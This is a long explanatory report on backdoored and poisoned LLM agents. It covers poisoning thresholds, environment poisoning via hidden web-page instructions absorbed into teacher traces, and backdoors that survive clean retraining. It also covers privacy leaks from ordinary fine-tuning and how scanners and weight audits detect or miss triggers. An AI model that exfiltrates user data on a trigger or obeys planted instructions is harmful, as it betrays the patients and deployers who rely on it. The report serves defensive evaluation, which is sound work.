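Work on simpler backdoors had already shown that the number of poisoned documents matters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with about 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

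Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour.

Writing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and Souly and colleagues left agents to later research. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested agents on two standard benchmarks: τ-bench, in which an agent serves customers by calling tools, and WebArena, in which it carries out tasks on websites. The hidden behaviour sent a customer's details or the user's goal to an outside server. The table compares the studies' results, though the studies differ in models, training methods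 and definitions of success.

| Study | Hidden behaviour | Too few examples | Enough examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, training from scratch | Writing gibberish | 100 | 250 |
| Boisvert and colleagues, customer service | Sending customer details to a server | 80 (1.0% success) | 100 (97.1% success) |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web tasks | Sending the user's goal to a server | Fewer than 225 | 454 (99.1% success) |
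| Pallakonda and colleagues | Uploading passwords and keys | Fewer than 750 | Usually 1,000 or more |

The 100 examples in the customer-service test were about 2.5% of the training data, and the 454 examples in the web test were about 1%. One contractor could supply that many examples.

The same kind of leak took 100 examples in one study and at least 750 in another, so neither number is a general threshold. Boisvert and colleagues updated all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model over five passes through the data, while Pallakonda and colleagues trained an adapter on a smaller model over two passes. Model size also seems to matter. With 200 poisoned examples, a 3-billion-parameter customer-service agent leaked data in 47% of tasks, while models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all leaked it in about 99.7%, so choosing a larger model within this range gives the deployer no protection.

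The kind of trigger also mattered. In the web tests, a passage of normal-looking text worked in 98.2% of tasks when 5% of the training data was poisoned, while a string of random identifiers of the same length worked in only 8.4%. Ordinary text is easier for the model to learn and harder for a person to spot, so an attacker has good reason to use it. Searching a dataset for strange strings would miss these triggers.

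### How an honest supplier can ship a compromised agent

Suppliers train agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did in response. Paying people to produce traces is expensive, so suppliers often have a strong model (the teacher) carry out thousands of tasks and then train a smaller, cheaper model (the student) on its traces. Boisvert and colleagues tested three ways an attacker could contaminate the student without the supplier's knowledge.

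The simplest attack is to sell or donate poisoned traces. In the customer-service test, the trigger looked like a standard notice in a customer's record. The poisoned traces showed the agent reading the notice, sending the customer's details to an outside server, and then finishing the task the customer had asked for. In the web test, the trigger was text in a page's code that an agent reads but a browser does not display. A reviewer who checked only whether the agent had completed its task would have approved both kinds of trace.

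The attacker can also publish a compromised base model and wait for an honest supplier to fine-tune it. The clinic's medical supplier could have fine-tuned such a model, since it probably did not train its own. Searching the supplier's data would not reveal the attack, because that data would be clean.

In the third case, the attacker hides instructions on a web page or in a tool's output, without directly changing the dataset or the model. The teacher encounters these instructions while collecting traces. If it follows them, the trace records a successful leak, and the student learns to imitate it. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. It turns a single successful prompt injection against the teacher into a lasting weakness in the student.

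They simulated this case by adding hidden instructions to some of the pages and tool outputs shown to the teacher. In the customer-service test, 200 of about 4,000 traces were poisoned, and the student then leaked data in every task where it encountered the instructions. In the web test, 1,242 of about 54,000 traces were poisoned, and the student leaked data in 91.65% of tasks. The web traces had passed two automatic checks, in which one model described the goal of each trace and another kept only the traces that made sense for that goal. Off-the-shelf safety filters would not have removed enough of the remaining poisoned traces to prevent the attack.

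Before fine-tuning, the student models already obeyed the hidden instructions in 17% of customer-service tasks and 41% of web tasks, so training on the poisoned traces accounts for much of the effect but not all of it. The attacker also has to get the same instructions in front of the deployed agent. In the clinic's case, the attacker could do this by controlling a page of drug guidance that both the teacher and the clinic's model visited. Unlike a date or a common word used as a trigger, the instructions give a defender something to look for, because they are visible in the page's code.

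The experiment does not show how often a supplier's teacher would come across such a page by chance, because the researchers decided how many pages to poison. An attacker on the open web would have to control pages that the teacher was likely to visit, and could not check how many poisoned traces reached the dataset.

The compromised agent would do well in the supplier's own tests, giving the supplier a reason to release it. In the customer-service test, the 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of tasks before fine-tuning and 43.8% after it was fine-tuned on traces from the poisoned environment. A similar model fine-tuned on clean traces completed 41.7%. The scores are close because the leak does not interfere with the task.

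Attacks that interrupt the task are easier to notice. Boisvert and colleagues trained one web agent to go to the attacker's website when triggered, instead of sending data in the background. It did so in 69% of tasks but completed only 5% of them.

In the revised version of their paper, presented in May 2026, Boisvert and colleagues report that their agents leaked confidential information over 80% of the time, a figure that most of their main results exceed. The agents also leaked data in tasks that the poisoned traces did not cover. Agents with 7 billion parameters that had learned to leak from a shop's customer service traces did so in 82% to 98% of airline tasks, depending on how much of the training data was poisoned. Agents with 3 billion parameters did so in 1% to 55% of tasks.

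### Why clean fine-tuning may leave the leak in place

Further training on clean data did not remove the behaviour in experiments by Boisvert and colleagues. They fine-tuned compromised customer-service agents on up to 5,000 clean examples, and the agents still leaked data in more than 90% of triggered tasks. They also retrained web agents on a clean copy of the originally poisoned dataset, and these still leaked every time. The agents got better at their work at first, which a supplier could easily mistake for a sign that the retraining had removed the behaviour.

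The conditions of these tests favoured the attacker. The compromised customer-service agents were trained on data that was 50% poisoned, and the web agents on data that was 25% poisoned, which may have made the behaviour unusually persistent. The full retraining of the customer-service agents also used a learning rate one-tenth of the rate used to implant the backdoor, so each step changed the weights less. Souly and colleagues found that clean training gradually weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

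Reinforcement learning on clean tasks did not help either. Boisvert and colleagues took a customer-service agent trained on data that was only 5% poisoned and rewarded it for completing 200 tasks that did not contain the trigger. After three passes, its success rate had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but it still leaked data 99.6% of the time when the trigger was present, compared with 99.7% before. Because the trigger was absent from these tasks, the agent never leaked anything that the training could penalise. Even if it had, the reward depended only on completing the task, so the agent could have leaked data and still earned it.

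Clean fine-tuning removed TrojanStego's hidden messages, but that model hid data in everything it wrote, so every clean example trained it against the behaviour. Clean examples without a trigger give a model little training in what to do when the trigger appears. The clinic's old letters contain no tool calls, so fine-tuning on them would probably do even less to change how the model uses its tools.

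## Leaks caused by ordinary fine-tuning, without an attacker

An honest supplier can also produce a model that leaks private data. For example, the clinic's supplier might train its model on conversations with a warm, thorough assistant so that it writes letters in the same style. The model may then include information in a letter that the recipient should not see. If the supplier also trained the model on an earlier customer's records, it may repeat details about that customer's patients.

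### When passing something on counts as a leak

When the clinic's model writes to someone who is supposed to get a letter, it is not obvious what counts as a leak. Contextual privacy is the judgement of whether sharing a piece of information suits the setting and the recipient. The idea comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004), which treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information, not as secrecy. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes each flow by five elements: the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the transmission principle (the method or condition of sharing).

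Suppose a patient of the clinic takes an antidepressant and needs a knee operation. The clinic's letter to the anaesthetist should mention the drug, because it may affect the anaesthetic. The clinic also writes to the patient's employer to confirm six weeks of sick leave, and mentioning the drug in that letter would breach the patient's privacy. The sender, the patient and the fact are the same in both letters, but the recipient is different. If the patient had asked the clinic to tell the employer about the drug, the transmission principle would be different and mentioning it would be acceptable.

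People disagree about such norms, which also change over time. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) concludes that it may not be possible to encode them completely. Tests of contextual privacy therefore focus on cases where most people would agree.

### Two tests of discretion

PrivacyLens contains 493 scenarios drawn from American privacy rules, research on vulnerable groups and suggestions from crowdworkers. In each one, an agent has looked through somebody's emails, calendar or notes and is about to send a message. For example, an employee's calendar shows lunch with a recruiter, and the agent is writing to the employee's manager. A tester can ask the model whether sharing the information is acceptable, or let the model write the message and check what it reveals.

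*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025) tests which stored personal facts a model reveals when it writes messages. It uses ten invented people with about 147 facts each, puts the facts into the model's context, and asks for messages such as a loan application or a letter to a landlord. For each task, a fact is necessary to share, inappropriate to share, or too unclear to label. The violation score is the share of facts that the model reveals at least once in a task where they are inappropriate. The completeness score is the share of necessary facts that the model includes. The second score is needed because a model that reveals nothing would be useless but still have a perfect violation score.

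Models do badly on this test even before further fine-tuning. GPT-4o had a violation score of 14.8% and included only 43.9% of the necessary facts. Qwen-3 32B included 57.6% but had a violation score of 69.1%. Violation scores are high partly because each model gets five attempts at every task. If a model has a 5% chance of revealing a fact on one attempt, it has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of revealing it at least once in five. GPT-5's violation score rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40 tasks, and to 25.1% with five attempts at each.

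### An assistant that asks and one that goes ahead

Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) investigated in *Privacy Collapse* whether fine-tuning makes this worse. They had GPT-4o-mini invent 3,000 requests to an office assistant, such as scheduling a meeting or finding a document, and write two answers to each that solve the task equally well. One answer comes from a proactive assistant that uses any emails, files or logs it can reach, and the other from a cautious assistant that asks the user first. In one example, a user asks about their last appointment. Both assistants give the doctor's name, the date and the time, but the proactive one adds that it noted the user's back pain and found some articles about it.

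The researchers fine-tuned six models on each set of answers and tested them on PrivacyLens and CIMemories, whose scenarios are unlike the training data. They report the change in accuracy relative to the original model:

Δ = (Acc_fine-tuned − Acc_original) / Acc_original

The proactive models' scores fell by an average of 70.2% on PrivacyLens and about 15% on CIMemories. According to the paper's main text, the cautious models' scores fell by less than 1.5%. The paper's appendix gives the PrivacyLens scores themselves:

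| Model | Original | Proactive version | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 5.6% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.5% | 50.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 11.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.2% | 1.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5% | 39.6% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.4% | 24.6% | 62.0% |

These scores contradict the 1.5% figure. Three of the cautious models lost 14% to 17% of their original score, and the average loss across all six was about 7.5%. Fine-tuning on cautious answers therefore seems to have made some models slightly less discreet as well. The proactive versions still did far worse, and since both versions were trained on the same requests, the difference must come from the answers.

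Whether the proactive answers were benign is debatable. Goel and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to write an answer that is "seemingly helpful but crosses boundaries" and to note which privacy norm the answer violated. They argue that the resulting data contains no explicit violations, because a personal assistant is allowed to use its owner's files. But few honest suppliers would ask for answers that cross boundaries, so the 70.2% fall is a poor guide to how large a fall they would cause by accident.

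### The effect of everyday training data

Goel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on 3,000 examples from each of several public datasets. Training on conversations in which one person responds sympathetically to another's feelings lowered the models' PrivacyLens scores by 24.3% and 20.4%, respectively. Real customer-support conversations lowered them by 17.1% and 18.9%, while school mathematics problems made almost no difference (1.7%).

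GPT-4.1-mini originally answered 95.5% of the questions correctly. A relative fall of 20.4% reduces that to about 76%, so the share of wrong answers rises from 4.5% to about 24%, more than five times as high.

Goel and colleagues found two further risk factors. First, they added an invented profile of the user, with details such as age, job and income, to the sympathetic conversations. The assistant did not need these details to reply, but GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 33.3%, compared with 24.3% without the profile. Second, they fine-tuned the models on programs that print the value of each variable as they run, to help programmers find mistakes. The scores fell by 20.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.8% for GPT-4.1-mini, although the programs had nothing to do with people. They suggest that the models learn to treat anything in their context as something they may show. That would explain all of these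 results, but it remains a hypothesis.

The clinic's letters contain personal details and are often very sympathetic, so fine-tuning on them could make the model more likely to reveal private information even if the supplier's fine-tuning did not. However, the study did not test medical letters.

An attacker could also cause the change on purpose. In models trained to be proactive only after a trigger, the trigger lowered privacy scores by between 8.2% and 14.4%. A supplier caught doing this could plausibly blame carelessness.

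### The definition of privacy collapse

Goel and colleagues define privacy collapse by two conditions. Let C be a context that contains sensitive information, and let L = 1 mean that the model discloses some of it inappropriately. The first condition is that fine-tuning raises the average chance of a leak by more than a threshold τ:

E[P_fine-tuned(L = 1 | C) − P_original(L = 1 | C)] > τ

The second is that performance on ordinary safety and capability tests changes by no more than a small amount ε:

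|Perf(fine-tuned) − Perf(original)| ≤ ε

If the clinic's original model overshares in 5 of 100 letters and the fine-tuned one in 25, the average rise is 0.20. That counts as collapse if τ is 0.1 and the other test scores hold steady. The definition requires only that τ be above zero, so a rise of one letter in 100 could also count. A deployer therefore can't judge how bad the problem is from the word "collapse" alone.

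### Why other tests missed the change

To check the second condition, the researchers ran two other tests on the models trained on sympathetic and customer-support conversations. AgentHarm measures whether an agent refuses plainly malicious tasks, and CommonSenseQA measures everyday knowledge. AgentHarm scores changed by at most 2%, and CommonSenseQA scores stayed level or improved, while PrivacyLens scores fell by about a fifth.

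This is consistent with what the tests measure. A request for a sick-leave letter is polite and legal, so a model can reliably refuse to help criminals and still write the letter. The mistake is one sentence in an otherwise good letter, and neither test measures that kind of mistake. However, the comparison excludes the proactive models, whose privacy scores fell furthest and which may have changed in ways that a safety test would detect.

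Other fine-tuned models do fail safety tests. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh trained open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of real customer-support messages from a booking service. The share of harmful requests that the models firmly refused fell from 42.6% to below 10%. Safety declined most when the messages still contained personal details. A supplier who safety-tested these models would have seen a problem, but not that it involved privacy.

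### What changes inside the model

Goel and colleagues also looked for the change inside Llama 3 8B, which processes text in 32 layers before it chooses the next token. They estimated whether the model favoured sharing or withholding the information after each layer, averaged over 50 PrivacyLens scenarios. The original model favoured neither in the early layers and withholding near the end. The proactive version favoured neither through most of the layers, then favoured sharing.

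Next, they subtracted the model's average internal activity for sharing answers from its average activity for withholding answers. This gives a direction in the model's internal space, which they compared before and after fine-tuning on a scale from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite). The directions for common-sense questions stayed closely aligned in every layer, but those for privacy diverged sharply from about layer 25 and reached −0.75 in the last layer.

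The last layer comes just before the answer, so a reversal there mostly confirms that the model now gives the opposite answer. The divergence in the layers before it is better evidence that fine-tuning affected privacy more than general knowledge. But the researchers ran this analysis only on one small model trained on the proactive answers, not on models trained on everyday data.

### What a lower score means for the clinic

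The PrivacyLens result is less clear than the size of the drop in accuracy suggests. In the prompt that the paper reproduces, the model must answer "(A) Yes" or "(B) No" to whether it is acceptable to include the information. The right answer is always "No". After proactive fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini got only about 8 of the 493 questions right. The paper calls scores like this "near-random", but guessing would get half right, so the model was answering "Yes" almost every time. It may have lost the ability to judge when information should be withheld, or it may have learned to answer "Yes" to any question. Adding questions whose right answer is "Yes" would help distinguish these explanations.

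Answers to such questions also predict behaviour poorly. When Shao and colleagues let models write the messages, Claude 3 Sonnet leaked information in 38% of scenarios, although it had answered 99.8% of the questions correctly. Adding an instruction to protect privacy raised Llama 3 8B's score on the questions from 31% to 72% but lowered its leak rate only from 21.3% to 20.5%.

CIMemories is closer to the clinic's work because the model writes a whole message. In one example, a nurse with a suspended licence wants to move to another project. The original GPT-4.1 gave her team lead two general reasons: changes in her work schedule and her professional development commitments. The proactive version mentioned her reduced hours, her performance in a training course and "the licensing situation". Of the leaks that Goel and colleagues classified for this model, about 74% mainly involved stored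 personal identifiers that the task did not require, usually a home address. The other 26% were medical or legal details that went to a suitable recipient who did not need them.

The average fall on this test is smaller, at 15%, but is probably a better guide to what a model would write. It comes from 100 scenarios, judged by another language model, GPT-5-nano. Two people checked 30 of the answers and agreed with each other on 93.3% of them. The paper reports that the judge agreed with them in most cases but gives no rate. Other researchers may have trouble repeating the test. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that much of the CIMemories data came without labels. This is partly deliberate, because its creators left unclear cases unlabelled.

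All six models are old by the standards of late 2026, and five of them are available only through OpenAI. Llama 3 8B is the only one the clinic could run on its own server. Newer models can reason at length before they answer, which may help. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that a reasoning version of Qwen-3 30B committed fewer violations than the ordinary version, and its responses were about as complete.

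Both tests also use situations where leaks are especially likely. A typical CIMemories task has about 84 facts to withhold and 7 to share, whereas the context for a referral letter contains mostly relevant facts about one patient. The clinic should therefore see fewer leaks than the benchmarks show, unless its memory store fills up with unrelated notes. The scores are more useful for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning than for predicting how many letters will leak private facts.

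### Later evidence and remedies

No one appears to have repeated the Privacy Collapse experiment independently. Choudhari and Singh's study is the closest, and it also found that ordinary customer-support data makes models leak. An earlier study, *Decomposed Trust* (2025), gave Llama 2 models personal details during a conversation and then asked for them back. Fine-tuning the models for particular tasks made them more likely to reveal the details in some cases and less likely in others.

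A supplier can reduce the problem by filtering the training examples. Goel and colleagues scored the sympathetic conversations by how far each one pushed the model away from the withholding direction. The worst were those in which a user described their feelings at length and the assistant sympathised. Removing the worst 10% of examples cut the fall in PrivacyLens scores from 24.3% to 14.9% for GPT-4o-mini and from 20.4% to 11.1% for GPT-4.1-mini. Diluting the data with cautious examples was less effective. When half of the office-assistant answers were cautious, GPT-4o-mini's score still fell by 65%, compared with 98.1% when all were proactive.

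The clinic cannot change the supplier's training data, but it can limit which stored notes the model receives. *HEAMS* (2026) tested a memory system that retrieves a note only if the task requires it. Across 729 tasks, this reduced the share of inappropriate details that leaked from 35.3% to 16.7%, while the share of helpful answers fell from 74.9% to 70.1%. The share of answers that were both helpful and free of leaks rose from 30.9% to 46.0%. This approach should help however the supplier trained the model, because it withholds unneeded notes from the model.

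*PrivacyFlow* (2026) has an agent work out who would receive which information before it acts. Letting the agent consult the user improved the results further, but an agent that asks too often is much less useful. Telling the model to be careful helps less. In the CIMemories experiments, stricter instructions made GPT-5 leave out necessary facts as well as inappropriate ones.

### Records from the supplier's earlier customers

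A fine-tuned model can also leak data that did not come from the clinic using it. If the supplier trained its medical model on letters from an earlier customer, the model may have memorised parts of them, and every clinic that downloads the model receives those parts too. A patient's name or diagnosis from those letters could then appear in another clinic's draft.

Choudhari and Singh provide the most direct evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can cause leaks by accident. They asked their booking-support models philosophical questions. The models trained on messages with personal details sometimes included sensitive identifiers in their answers, even though the questions did not ask for any. Choudhari and Singh recommend removing those details before training, for safety as well as privacy.

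Results from real hospital records are less alarming. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 German discharge summaries. They gave each model the text just before a patient's or doctor's name, plus the name's first letter, and checked whether it completed the name. Llama 3.2 1B did so 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times after, but it produced only 15 different names both times. The larger Llama 3.1 8B completed 83 names before fine-tuning and only 48 after. The models had never seen these private records before fine-tuning, so many of their correct answers at that stage were probably lucky guesses at common names.

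The same study compared four ways to reduce memorisation. Differential privacy cut one measure of memorisation by more than 60% on the discharge summaries, but training was unstable. Two methods that a supplier applies after fine-tuning gave steadier results: making the model unlearn selected names, and training it to prefer text with the names removed.

Someone who looks for a particular person's data can find more. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, studied a provider that fine-tunes a model on its users' medical or legal conversations. They added invented personal details to existing questions and answers, then tried to recover those details from the fine-tuned model. The attacker knows a person's name and compares the probability the model assigns to, say, a date of birth after that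 name with the probability it assigns to the same date in a general sentence. A large difference suggests that the model learned the date from that person's record. The attack was considerably more successful when the attacker knew a little more about the person, such as their symptoms. The attack requires the model's probabilities, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model can calculate.

Older results need more caution. *Does fine-tuning GPT-3 with the OpenAI API leak personally-identifiable information?* (2023) used about 1,000 requests to recover more than a quarter of the personal details in a set of about 150 emails. Prompts from outside the training set worked about as well as those from inside it. But the emails came from Enron, an energy company whose messages are public, and Furukawa and Oprea point out that a model may have been trained on such data before fine-tuning.

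Further training can also make memorised records easier to recover. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, trained adapters that raised the recovery of email addresses from 42% to 63% in a model that had once learned them, but made no difference in one that had not. This was a deliberate attack on small models, and the clinic's own fine-tuning might not have the same effect. But a model that does not reveal an earlier customer's records when the clinic downloads it may still do so after further training.

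## Checking a model before it is deployed

Before the clinic connects its model to patient records, it can scan the files, test how the model behaves and analyse the weights. Each check finds only some problems, and several need a clean model for comparison, which a small clinic is unlikely to have.

### File scans, signatures and provenance records

File scanners look for malicious code in a model's files, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats as ordinary malware. Loading a model from an older file format can run such code, because these formats store the model as instructions that the computer carries out to rebuild it in memory. The safetensors format stores only the weights and their names and shapes, so loading a safetensors file runs none of the supplier's code.

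That protection covers only the weights file. A supplier can publish safetensors weights next to separate program files, like the key-stealing code that got past four scanners, so the clinic has to refuse those files too. Neither measure tests what the model has learned to do.

A digital signature shows that whoever holds a certain key released this exact file. It can expose an imitation such as the fake Privacy Filter model, because the impostor does not have the real supplier's key, but it does not protect against a supplier who planted the leak. A provenance record lists what the supplier says went into the model, such as its base model and datasets. It does not prove that the list is complete, but if researchers later find a backdoor in a base model, the clinic can use the record to check whether its own model derives from that one.

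### Why benchmarks miss conditional behaviour

Pallakonda and colleagues tested whether they could use safety and factuality benchmarks to distinguish their poisoned SilentCall models from clean ones. They used TruthfulQA to test for common misconceptions, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs for social bias, and XSTest for needless refusals.

The benchmarks did not reliably distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones. On TruthfulQA, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter model scored within 0.3 points of the clean fine-tuned version. Both scored below the original model, so the drop came from fine-tuning in general rather than from the poisoning. On XSTest, the poisoned models did better than the clean one. The only sizeable gap was on BBQ, at one model size, and Pallakonda and colleagues could not rule out chance because they had trained only one clean model for comparison.

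A benchmark score can miss a backdoor because it averages results over ordinary questions, while a backdoor acts only when its trigger is present. If 5 of 1,000 questions contained the trigger and the model got all five wrong, its score would fall by only half a percentage point. SilentCall would not lower the score at all, because it completes the user's task correctly and performs the upload in addition.

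Other backdoors do show up in benchmark scores. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models for *ToxScreen* and found that their TruthfulQA scores differed from those of matching clean models by up to 10%. Backdoors that made a model hostile towards a subject or a person raised the score, and backdoors that switched off refusals lowered it. None of these backdoors stole data, and a hidden change of attitude is probably more likely to affect factual answers than an extra tool call is. A customer would also need the matching clean model to know that the score was unusual.

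A behavioural test therefore has to create the condition that sets off the backdoor. The clinic could fill the records with invented patients and log every tool call while it moves the system date forward, holds very long conversations and raises many medical topics. This test would have caught SilentCall in 2025 if the tester had tried a date in 2026. However, it finds only the triggers the tester thinks of, and Pallakonda and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to build a more systematic stress test.

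### Making the hidden call slip out

High-temperature probing does not require the trigger. A language model gives every possible next token a probability p, and the temperature T controls how closely the software follows those probabilities when it picks one:

p_new ∝ p^(1/T)

Suppose the token that starts a malicious call is 1,000 times less likely than the normal one at temperature 1. At temperature 2, it is only about 32 times less likely (roughly the square root of 1,000). A backdoored model therefore sometimes makes the malicious call at a high temperature even without the trigger.

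With greedy decoding, the six poisoned SilentCall models made the upload in at most 0.6% of requests without the trigger. The rate rose to 1.0–2.5% at a sampling temperature of 1.5 and to 2.1–4.1% at a temperature of 2. The clean models never made the upload in 12,000 trials. If a model makes the upload in 3% of requests, testing it with 100 prompts gives a 95% chance of seeing the upload at least once (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). At 2%, the chance is about 87%.

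The tester still has to recognise the malicious call. Pallakonda and colleagues searched for an upload they had written themselves, so they knew what to look for. They suggest that a program trained to spot dangerous tool calls could recognise them instead, but they did not test it on other hidden calls. The clinic could list every outside address in the model's tool calls and investigate the unfamiliar ones, though text sampled at T = 2 is often erratic and may contain addresses the model made up.

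An attacker can also weaken the signal by adding reinforcement learning, which reduced the upload rate at T = 2 from 2.96% to 2.06% in the smaller model. Probing for tool calls would not detect data hidden in the wording of a letter.

### Comparing the weights with a clean twin

The other offline method that detected SilentCall measures how far fine-tuning moved the weights. For each weight table, the tester works out what share of the weights lies below every possible value x, once for the suspect model and once for its base model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

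D = max |F_suspect(x) − F_base(x)|

All fine-tuning changes the weights, so D is hard to interpret without a comparison. Pallakonda and colleagues compared each poisoned model with a version they had trained only on the clean copies of the conversations. The table shows the largest D for any weight matrix.

| Model | Clean version | Poisoned version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
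| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The poisoned models moved further than the clean ones of the same size, even after equal numbers of training steps. But the clean 8-billion-parameter model moved about four times as far as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter one, so no single cut-off would work for both sizes. Comparing the models' internal activity on 500 prompts without the trigger gave weaker results, with ratios of 1.20 for the larger model and 1.04 for the smaller.

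To run this audit, the clinic would need the supplier's training method and a clean version of its data. Pallakonda and colleagues consider the audit practical for model hubs but not for ordinary users. Even a hub would depend on the supplier's description of the training, which a malicious supplier could falsify. The researchers did not test how inaccurate that description could be before the audit failed.

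### Reconstructing the trigger

Microsoft's scanner tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. According to Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples more strongly than the clean ones. The scanner uses this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The model often writes out pieces of its training data.
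2. It collects strings that recur in those outputs.
3. It scores each string by its effect on the model. A trigger tends to make the output less varied and different from normal, and the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the answers change.

The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model produce a fixed sentence. The scanner found 36 of these backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. In six other models, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner flagged five of them.

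The scanner does not need to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it often sets off the backdoor. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the full trigger. The last step also requires a way to measure changes in the model's output. The researchers measured similarity between answers for the fixed sentence and used a code analysis tool for the insecure code. To catch a leak through tools, a tester would have to count unexpected tool calls, but the researchers did not try this.

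Several of the privacy attacks, such as the leak that depends on text length, have no fixed phrase to recover. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran Microsoft's scanner on 18 models in which a type of task, such as writing verse, set off the hidden behaviour, and it flagged none of them. Models also vary in how much they memorise. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), one backdoored model wrote freely 512 times, and only one of the texts was related to its backdoor.

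Testing a list of candidate triggers one at a time is simpler, but it can find the real trigger only if the list includes it. Hughes and colleagues tested a list of about 24,000 random tokens, to which they had added the real trigger. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests. Three methods that searched without a list never found the trigger and produced strings that make many models misbehave. A string that sets off bad behaviour therefore doesn't prove that somebody planted a backdoor.

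Even a tester who knows the hidden action in advance may not be able to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to do so by analysing the model's internal activity. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic cases.

### Comparing a model with its base

Sun and colleagues' own method looks for planted content instead of a trigger phrase. It compares the suspect model's next-token probabilities with those of its base model on 141 types of task, and picks the three types where they differ most. It then samples answers from both models and looks for text that appears in at least 60% of the suspect model's answers and in none of the base model's.

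The method identified the poisoned task in 56 of 108 poisoned models. Many of the attacks it missed rarely worked, and it found 45 of the 53 that worked at least 60% of the time. It flagged one of 30 clean models. But when the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, it passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. A leak would copy different patient details each time, though the attacker's address might recur. The researchers did not test tool calls.

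Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 harmless prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models' activity still differs. The clean model never learns the hidden behaviour, so the difference should be large near the trigger that activates it. In eight backdoored models, prompts with the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Prompts that only resembled the trigger, which a tester is more likely to have, scored between 0.5 and 33 standard deviations above. The method ranks prompts by how suspicious they are, but it doesn't establish whether a model has a backdoor. The researchers had also made sure that the test prompts included some close to each trigger.

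Other work shows that a model's internal activity clearly reveals a backdoor trigger once the trigger is in the prompt. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but the triggers were known beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes similar results and warns that an attacker could train a backdoor to avoid a known detector. These methods seem better suited to monitoring a running model than to approving one before deployment.

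### Reading the weights without running the model

Some scanners check a suspect model for backdoors without running it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly the changes fine-tuning made to a model's early layers act on each token in its vocabulary. All fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, so Khilar compares the result with about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model and picks the token that stands out most. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, that token was part of the trigger.

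The models had fewer than 500 million parameters and had learned an artificial question-answering task. Khilar also built attacks against the method. When the attacker trained the model to keep this measurement low, the method failed and the backdoor still worked every time.

Scanners for LoRA adapters have similar limits. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Poisoning had concentrated the adapters' weight changes in fewer directions. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also got perfect separation on its test set, using little more than the overall size of the weight changes. But Khilar cites a study in which accuracy fell as models grew. The chance that a poisoned adapter scored higher than a clean one fell from 100% at 1.5 billion parameters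 to 65% at 7 billion, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on several years of trojan detection research funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Analysing a model's weights was fast but much less effective on large, complex models. Reconstructing triggers was arguably the most successful approach, but it needs far more computing power. According to the report, traditional detection methods are obsolete for today's largest language models.

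The table compares the scanners that reported countable results. The studies used different backdoors, so the success rates are not a ranking.

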